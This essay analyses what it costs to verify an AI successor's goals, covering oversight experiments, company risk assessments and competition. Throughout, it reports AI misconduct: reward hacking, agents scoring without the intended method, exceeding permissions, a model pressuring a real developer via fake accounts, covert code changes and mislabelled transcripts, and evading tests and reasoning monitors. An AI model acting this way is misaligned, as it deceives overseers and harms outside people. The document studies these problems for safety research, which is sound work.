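The helpful pattern lasts only until the overseer's skill levels off. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses may make the next overseer worse at its job. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the accumulated risk by a half-life, the number of handovers after which the chance of having kept control falls to one half. The half-life is about 30 handovers at the invented 2.3% risk per handover, fewer than seven at 10%, and about one at the failure rate estimated for Debate.

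### A strong student with a weak teacher

An older line of experiments tests whether the overseer has to be able to judge its successor's work at all. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong models on answers from much weaker models, including the wrong ones. They hoped that the strong models could already do the task, so that the weak models' answers would only have to show which task was intended.

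"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained a strong student model on a weaker teacher's labels and measured the *performance gap recovered*, which is how much of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on true answers the student closes. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on true answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% with an added training term that favored its own confident predictions. Training a series of progressively larger models, each on labels from the one before, worked best for chess puzzles.

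The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like conveying a designer's wishes. Burns and colleagues also point out that their strong models had read a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well. A superhuman successor will have no examples of superhuman work to learn from, so its best abilities might be harder to draw out.

Later work suggests that the size of the gap matters here too. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved much more under a teacher of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. But larger students also gained more. A 7-billion student improved more under a 3-billion teacher than a 3-billion student did under a 1.5-billion teacher. As in the oversight games, the result depends on both the gap and how the stronger system uses its extra ability.

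In April 2026 the problem briefly seemed nearly solved. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents given the same problem recovered 97% after five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000.

The agents' best method did less well in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and no significant improvement when the company tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also found ways to score well without using the weak teacher, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

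A more basic difficulty for verification cost is that a designer weaker than its successor has no equivalent of the study's server, which scored the agents' predictions against the true answers as often as they liked. The designer could copy the method, but it could not measure how much of the gap it had recovered. The study shows that searching for a training method has become very cheap, but it doesn't show that confirming the result on a stronger successor has.

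### Weak judges of strong debaters

In theory, a debate between two strong systems lets a weak judge check work it could not do itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine sets of questions and about five million calls to language models. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong, and with having the judge answer alone.

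Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. It clearly improved on the unaided judge only when the debaters had read an article that the judge had not. On the other questions, where the judge lacked skill rather than information, debate gave a small advantage or none. That is discouraging, because a successor will be ahead of its designer mainly in skill. However, stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, so a wider gap did not by itself reduce accuracy. When the researchers let the consultant choose its own side, judges found it just as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, whereas they were better at resisting wrong answers in debate.

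Two studies from 2026 help to explain these mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticise it and a weaker one judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. In the three where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. One judge verified solutions in 67–82% of cases with only a proposer, but in 16–31% when there was also a critic.

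This implies some capability gap is useful, since a critic with no more knowledge than the judge has nothing to add. But the three pairings that benefited were the most capable, and with only five pairings it is hard to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the models' general strength.

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may still fail when a model trains against its verdicts, because training rewards any wrong answer the judge approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When the same model was also trained to act as a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%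 with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

Training with the critic took more steps, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic itself. The critic also soon learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, so the researchers had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, which left it less room to explain subtle errors. They expect debate training to go wrong in this way unless designers restrict the players. They also warn that all these results come from mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong.

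### People as judges

Human overseers make errors too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Some read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, while others only talked to it. The extra arguments helped people when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In another experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

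The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. Much of that success could have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so the benefit shrinks as models improve.

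As a successor becomes more capable, its overseer also finds it harder to do better than deferring to it. Suppose the successor is right about 990 of 1,000 claims and the overseer judges each claim correctly 95% of the time. If the overseer accepts every claim, it lets through 10 errors. If it follows its own judgement, it catches nine or ten of them but rejects about 50 true claims, so on ordinary questions it should defer. But a designer can't verify that its successor shares its goals by deferring, because it would be relying on the successor's own answer.

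The way a debate is presented also affects the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate between two AI systems about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias in human judgement. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. For a judge otherwise equally likely to pick either side, the shift is equivalent to about 60 Elo points. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

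The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, since the researchers kept only debates in which the biased version had swayed at least one AI judge. But a successor trained to win debates would go through a similar selection. People in the study who explained their verdict by the physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things. Telling judges to look at such evidence might be an easy way to make them more accurate, but nobody has tested this yet.

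### What extra compute buys the overseer

Most of these experiments measure how often oversight succeeds at a roughly fixed level of effort. To measure how much effort oversight requires, a researcher would hold the capability gap fixed, vary the overseer's compute and record the remaining risk. Nobody seems to have published a full curve of risk against compute, but several experiments provide one or two points.

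The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They kept the same pair of models but turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. The judge became much easier to fool. Adding a critic helped, and following the critic with a rebuttal from the stronger model, which was the one being trained, helped more. With both, the restricted judge was nearly as accurate as the full judge with a critic alone, so the rebuttal made up for most of the lost reasoning. This suggests that a designer can shift some of the work of checking to the system it is checking, at least on problems where an honest rebuttal contains something useful. With the full judge, the rebuttal made no difference. Restricting the judge's reasoning also made it less capable, so the experiment varied the capability gap to some extent as well as the compute.

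Other results suggest that more compute helps only if it brings new information. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, having judges reason step by step or giving debaters more turns made little difference. Elasky and colleagues doubled the compute used for consultancy by adding a second, independent advocate. This did not significantly improve the verdicts in one pairing and made them worse in another. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, so a designer that only wants a verdict can skip the later rounds.

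Asking the same overseer repeatedly also has limits. Suppose it judges a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 60%, and each attempt is independent. A majority of about 100 attempts is then right 98% of the time. To reach the same reliability, the designer needs about 420 attempts at 55% and about 3,600 at 51.7%, the estimate for Debate. Halving the overseer's edge over a coin toss quadruples the number of attempts needed, so that number rises steeply as the capability gap widens and grows without limit as the edge approaches zero. If the overseer is wrong more often than right, more attempts make the majority less accurate. These figures are optimistic because one overseer's attempts are seldom independent.

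Better instructions sometimes improve oversight more than a more capable overseer does. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors and measured how far each fell short of the best possible score. The shortfall ranged from 30 to 49 percentage points and showed no clear relation to the model's capability, though with nine models the test could have detected only a large effect. In seven of the models, spelling out what to compare raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. A 20-line program could do the task perfectly. A designer checking its successor would benefit from such explicit instructions only if it knew what a successor with the wrong goal would do differently.

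Costs at full scale are unknown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols of this sort in production.

### Paying for a fixed level of risk

A designer can also choose the risk it will accept and see how much capability it has to give up. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have a strong agent propose several actions, including a safe default, and a group of weaker overseers score each one. An action's penalty is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

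U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own estimate of the action's usefulness, Δ is the penalty and λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is 1 if the action turned out to be a violation and 0 if not, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 clean actions to undo one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate settles at or below α even if the situations arrive in the worst possible order, provided that the default is always safe and enough caution always leads back to it.

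One experiment used 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem with different amounts of effort, and the patch written with the least effort was the safe default. About half the time, the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored every patch.

| Tolerated rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
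|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

To bring the rate of flawed patches down from 55% to 5%, the designer gave up about half the problems the agent would otherwise have solved. The result was only 2.3 percentage points better than always using the minimal patch, so at that level of risk the overseers recovered little of the stronger patches' value. The violation rate tracked its target in tests with one to ten overseers, and did so more closely when there were more of them.

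The experiment covers only one capability gap, but the theory suggests what would happen at a wider one. Let κ be the smallest penalty the overseers give any harmful action, and let B be the most that any action could gain over the default, by the agent's own estimate. Setting the caution level λ to B/κ is always enough to block every harmful action. If a more capable successor makes its harmful actions look half as different from the default, κ halves, so B/κ doubles, and the extra caution also blocks more good actions. If the overseers see no difference between a harmful action and the default, no level of caution is enough to block it.

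The method also needs feedback after each action on whether a violation occurred, and it learns by letting some happen. That may suit a manager trying to limit minor errors in thousands of laboratory decisions. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and a handover to a successor with the wrong goal might be one.

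## Company practice: what is spent on checking real successors

Every few months, AI companies decide whether to deploy a new model that their current models have helped to build and test. This is the closest real decision to the antibiotics manager's. But here the designer is a mixed team of people and models, in which people still choose the goals. Each successor is also only a little more capable than the last. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before deployment and judged it roughly in line with the existing trend. Company practice is therefore much better evidence about small increases in capability than about a large one.

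### How much of the work models do

According to Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that the company's staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model graded the work.

Models have improved more slowly at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

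According to a more recent figure, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The figure appears in Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces with a reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei treats that item as ordinary business.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside estimate of the overall effect, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all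 developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that OpenAI's public statements about its own research suggest the same thing. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

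METR measured the speed of progress, which isn't evidence about a model's goals but does affect how much a developer gives up by waiting for a check. If progress is twice as fast, a two-month delay forgoes as much capability as a four-month delay did before.

### One assessment, from training to verdict

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, sets out the case that Claude Mythos Preview was safe enough to use. Together with the model's system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and its tests, it covers the following ground:

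1. What to expect before looking at the model: how people will use it, how earlier models behaved, and how training might have given it bad goals.
2. The training process. Anthropic evaluated the environments in which the model practised, monitored the training data, and had testers try to defeat its monitoring of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for what it does. It also considered whether training had spoiled the tests by teaching the model to do well on them.
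3. Abilities that a model would need to hide a bad goal, such as reasoning without writing its thoughts down, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.
4. Behaviour and internal activity. The system card reports tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards and white-box analyses of its internals.

The third step is to test whether the model could deceive its examiners. If it can't keep a secret through a long task, its good behaviour in the other tests is better evidence of good goals. That evidence is weaker for a more capable successor, even one with equally good goals, because it would be better able to deceive.

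Earlier Claude models also help to grade later ones, so Anthropic tested them for bias towards Claude. It told models that Claude had written a transcript and measured whether their ratings rose. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card, reports that the bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but that the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The low bias is a good result, but an impartial grader can still miss a flaw it shares with the model it grades.

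Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, turns evidence of this kind into a verdict on later models, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Its central claim is that severe misalignment which nobody has noticed, and which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support the claim:

| Evidence | How unlikely Anthropic thinks this makes hidden, pervasive misalignment |
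|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments can support alone, which is reasonable only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic knows how earlier models behaved partly from the same kinds of test, so a flaw that those tests miss would weaken both the first argument and the last. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. The manager's worry about a successor that behaves well until it controls real trials is a worry about this kind of misalignment.

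The report also contains a two-page review by Claude of the risk assessment. Such a review may well catch a bad argument, but it is weak evidence about a model's goals, because a model with a hidden goal could write an equally good review.

Some of the report's disclosures concern lapses in the process itself. The lapses listed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, include training that exposed a model's reasoning to grading pressure, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The first matters because designers often read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to learn why it acted. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, designers learn less from reading it.

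For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. This seems the right time to check a successor, since a model can start to influence the next one as soon as its makers use it in their research.

### What the companies have published about cost

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the staff time, compute or delay that its own alignment assessment of a model required. The figures that do exist are for related work:

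| Work | Published figure | What it checked |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 10 business days of access | Ability to do AI research |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Rate of progress |
| Anthropic's search for unauthorised access to outside systems | 481 million transcripts scanned, 9.2 million of them then reviewed by Claude | Past conduct |
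| The companies' own alignment assessments | None | Goals |

METR's study of research speed took roughly 1,100 hours of labour, or $110,000 at $100 an hour. The full cost was higher, because Anthropic supplied free tokens and its staff gave about fifteen interviews. An outside study of a model's goals might need about as much labour if it had similar access, but nobody has published one to compare.

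The transcript search suggests what automated checking can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts would have cost about $92,000 if the average transcript was 10,000 tokens long and reading cost $1 per million tokens. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 770,000 hours.

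An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four incidents. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a batch that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about obvious break-ins, but the search would not reveal a model that had done slightly worse research than it could.

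There is also some evidence of delays. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. Those slowdowns and Anthropic's postponed training run served security as well as alignment, so the share of the delay due to checking goals is unknown.

Outside reviewers often finish after deployment. Anthropic's August report covered its models up to 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after that cutoff, and by then Anthropic had released the system card for Mythos 5.1. Nobody had to wait for the review, but people used the models for three months without its result.

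### Low risk because of limited ability

METR's October review is the most direct evidence of how much assurance this work provides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

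The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions were not changed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, relied partly on the models' limited ability. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, which relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because later evidence indicated that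 the model couldn't automate research.

A designer can't rely on this argument for a more capable successor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and a 1% chance that a model with such a goal could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The risk is then 0.05%. If a successor with such a goal would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2.5%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the designer must show that the chance of a harmful goal is at most 0.1%, one fiftieth of the earlier figure. The designer needs much stronger evidence about the successor's goals, even if those goals are no harder to inspect.

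Showing that a model's abilities are limited also gets harder. METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its 38 tasks and said it would have to develop harder ones. According to an article on the investor site Webull, Anthropic reported in August that its most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few evaluations of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

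An outsider in that position depends on what the company chooses to share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

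The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In the earlier *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

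### When the successor recognises the test

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. One of the tests behind this claim, based on an earlier security incident, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

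According to the news site Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw signs in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort that Astra knew it was being tested. The newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". It adds that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did, so the model may recognise tests more often than the figure shows. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

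In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that its successor has the wrong goal, and that such a successor would misbehave in 48% of tests if it believed the situations were real, while a good one never would. Five tests without misbehaviour then reduce the chance of a wrong goal to about 0.4%. But if there is a 90% chance that a bad successor would recognise every test and behave well, the same five results reduce it only to about 9%, and a thousand more would hardly change it.

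When a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, the designer can at least see which tests to improve. Discarding those tests may not help much, though, because a scenario that offers a strong temptation to misbehave probably also looks like a test.

Tests that run in the real world are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can cause real harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a security challenge with internet access, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet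 access by default in such tests, which makes them safer but perhaps also easier to recognise.

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test. This is the question a designer most needs to answer, and the two expert teams could not settle it from behaviour even though they studied the same models.

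### Who does the checking as research speeds up

Companies justify automated checking first by the volume of work to be checked. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Human engineers had missed all of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and Anthropic estimates that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

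Anthropic expects that if models take over more of the research, people will move most of their effort to oversight and verification. OpenAI monitors the full record of what Astra and similar models do in its internal work, including their chains of thought. Forkast reports that monitors given only a model's actions worked better on Astra than on its predecessor, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to follow. If that holds for later models, a designer could lose access to a successor's reasoning and still catch much of its misconduct.

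Critics reply that fast, automated checking doesn't help if nobody knows what to measure. Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to score well on alignment benchmarks.

The checkers may also be unreliable. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These experiments don't show how often a model does this in a company's real checks. But the companies want models to label transcripts, and finding an accidental bug is easier than catching a checker that deliberately helps the successor pass.

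The pace of research makes checking successors harder. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to double overall progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on computing power. If AI companies are producing new ideas two to three times as fast, and labour and experiments matter equally in producing them, the researchers need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is about ten times as much.

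Suppose a company spends 180 days developing each model and 20 days checking it. Half of the checking time goes to running tests and reading transcripts, and the other half to people deciding what the ambiguous results mean. If AI halves development to 90 days and makes the testing and reading ten times faster, the check takes 11 days, or about 12% as long as development, compared with 11% before. The companies' approach works well up to this point.

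If development halves again to 45 days, however, the check can't fall below the 10 days people need, which is about 22% of development time. The company can accept a proportionally longer delay, give people less time to judge each successor, or let models make those judgements too. Letting models judge saves the most time, but people then have to trust those models' goals.

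## Competition: what checking costs against rivals who skip it

While a company waits ten days for people to judge a new model, its rivals can keep working. Besides weighing the time and effort a check takes against the danger to its goals, a designer with rivals has to consider that if it falls far enough behind, it may lose the resources it needs to pursue those goals at all. Suppose a second AI manager runs a competing antibiotics programme. It is an indifferent designer, so it hands over control as soon as it has trained a more powerful successor.

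### Can a careful designer copy a reckless one?

A 2022 argument about competition among AIs gives a reason to expect designers like the second manager to win. It starts from the fact that some values help an agent gain resources. An agent that values hard work will usually gather more than one that values leisure, so over time the hard worker's values have more influence on what happens.

A patient agent seems to have an answer to this. The leisure lover can work as hard as its rival until the competition ends, then rest. If every sophisticated agent did this, competition would stop favouring some values over others. What AIs eventually did with their winnings would then depend on the values they happened to start with.

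But the leisure lover gets its holiday only if it still wants one when the competition ends. By then it may have rebuilt itself many times, and each time it had to check that the new version still wanted holidays. An agent that wants its successors to be powerful, whatever they value, can skip that check. The leisure lover can copy everything else its rival does, but it can't skip the check without putting its own goal at risk.

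The same holds when an agent sends out copies or delegates. Several countries founded colonies that later broke away, and some became very influential. They were failures for a ruler who wanted loyal subjects, but a great success for one who only wanted the country to have powerful offshoots. Keeping every settler under close control would have prevented that success.

On this argument, selection will favour an intermediate level of *fidelity*, meaning how closely successors resemble their designers. The most reckless designers don't necessarily win, because few of their descendants resemble them. As an invented example, suppose a designer with no check has time to make ten successors, of which eight share its goals. With a quick check it has time for nine, of which 95% share its goals, or 8.55 on average. With an exhaustive check it has time for only five, nearly all of which share its goals.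 After ten generations, designers using the quick check have about twice as many like-minded descendants as those using none, and about 200 times as many as those using the exhaustive check.

The best level of fidelity depends on the surroundings. Where there are plenty of unclaimed resources, such as an empty solar system or a new kind of processor, a designer gains more by moving fast and checking less. Where the supply is fixed, rushing gains less. According to this argument, the best level is rarely the highest possible in either case, so values keep drifting and competition keeps acting on them.

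One objection is that selection needs many generations, and there may be only a few. An AI clever enough to rebuild itself might soon learn to pass its goals on reliably, and its successors' goals would then stop changing. It would also be odd for an AI with goals not to care whether its successor pursued them. But suppose 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a stronger successor because they can't check whether it shares their goals. The hundredth, which doesn't care or has wrongly concluded that its successor is safe, builds one anyway. So indifference could matter even if it were rare, unless the other 99 could stop the hundredth.

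An unchecked successor may also not inherit its designer's indifference. If the second manager's successor turns out to want only paperclips, it will start checking its own successors and lose the advantage of skipping those checks. Selection could preserve indifference among thousands of competing lines without anyone checking for it, but with only a handful of competitors, the advantage might last only a generation or two.

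### Where verification cost fits

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, called the patient agent's answer the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. The influence they gain must be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it. If people control 99% of the world's resources, they can divide into 99 groups that each do as well as an AI with the other 1%, so they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

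Christiano considers the assumption a good approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks alignment is the most important. Suppose people can build very powerful AIs but can't choose their goals, and the AIs all end up wanting paperclips. "Build the most powerful AI you can" is then a good strategy for anyone who wants paperclips, but nobody else can use it. Verification cost is a milder version of this failure. The careful manager can still use the strategy, but it takes longer to build powerful AIs and has to reject some of its successors.

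The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of competitive disadvantage in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* The first comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at a goal. This may be hard for every goal, or harder for some than others, for example because clicks are easier to measure than goodness. The second comes from the content of the goal and would remain even if alignment took no effort. An agent that refuses to lie, or has to protect frail human bodies, may lose to one without these commitments.

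The cost of verification depends partly on how hard it is to tell what a trained network is aiming at, and partly on what the designer values. A designer that wants paperclips and one that wants honest drug trials both have to check their successor's goals, but a designer that doesn't care whether its successor shares its goals can skip the check. Carlsmith mentions this possibility when he says that designers with some value systems may care less about drift and save what others spend on preventing it. Designers that do care can spend less if their goals are easier to check, as explicit formulas are, so competition could favour simple goals as well as indifference.

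Better checking methods would help a designer that checks its successors compete with rivals that don't, though they couldn't do the same for an agent that refuses to lie. If confirming a successor's goals took no time or resources, a rival that didn't care about its successor's goals would save nothing by skipping the check.

### What one check is worth

To compare the options of a designer that wants to preserve its goals, suppose that a successor is worth 1 if it shares those goals, and that 20% of candidates do not. Checking causes a delay that reduces the value of every outcome by 15%. The check rejects 80% of bad candidates and 10% of good ones. After a rejection, the designer keeps its old system, which is worth 0.5.

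Of 100 candidates, 72 good ones and 4 bad ones pass the check, and the other 24 are rejected. If a bad successor is worth 0, the average value with the check is 0.72 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.84 before accounting for the delay and 0.71 after. Without the check, the average is 0.80. The table gives the same calculation for bad successors worth less than 0.

| Policy | Bad successor worth 0 | Bad successor worth −1 | Bad successor worth −10 |
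|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-preserving designer deploys unchecked | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| Goal-preserving designer checks first | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Goal-preserving designer keeps the old system | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Indifferent designer deploys unchecked | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So even a designer that cares about its goals should sometimes skip the check. With these numbers, it should skip the check if a bad successor is worth more than about −0.5. It should check if the value is between about −0.5 and −6.3, and it should not build the successor at all if the value is lower.

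With the same numbers, checking is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the value by less than 5% when a bad successor is worth 0, or by up to 25% when it is worth −1. In the second case, the value of checking rises from 0.68 to about 0.73 if the designer can also train another candidate after each rejection and loses only another 15% to each further check.

Only part of the gap between the careful and the indifferent designer comes from the check. Even with a perfect, instant check, the careful designer would get only 0.90, because it would have to keep its old system 20% of the time. These values measure how satisfied each designer is by its own standards, not which of the two ends up with more power.

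### A race over 100 weeks

Suppose that capability doubles with each generation, and that a generation takes four weeks without a check and five with one. After 20 weeks, the unchecked line of systems has completed five generations and the checked line four, so the unchecked line is twice as capable. After 100 weeks, it has completed 25 generations to the other's 20 and is 32 times as capable. The ratio of their capabilities after t weeks is 2^(t/20), so it doubles every 20 weeks.

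The careful designer's lag is never more than a fifth of the time elapsed. At week 100, for example, it has what its rival had at week 80. Whether that lag is small or fatal depends on what the rival can do with a temporary lead.

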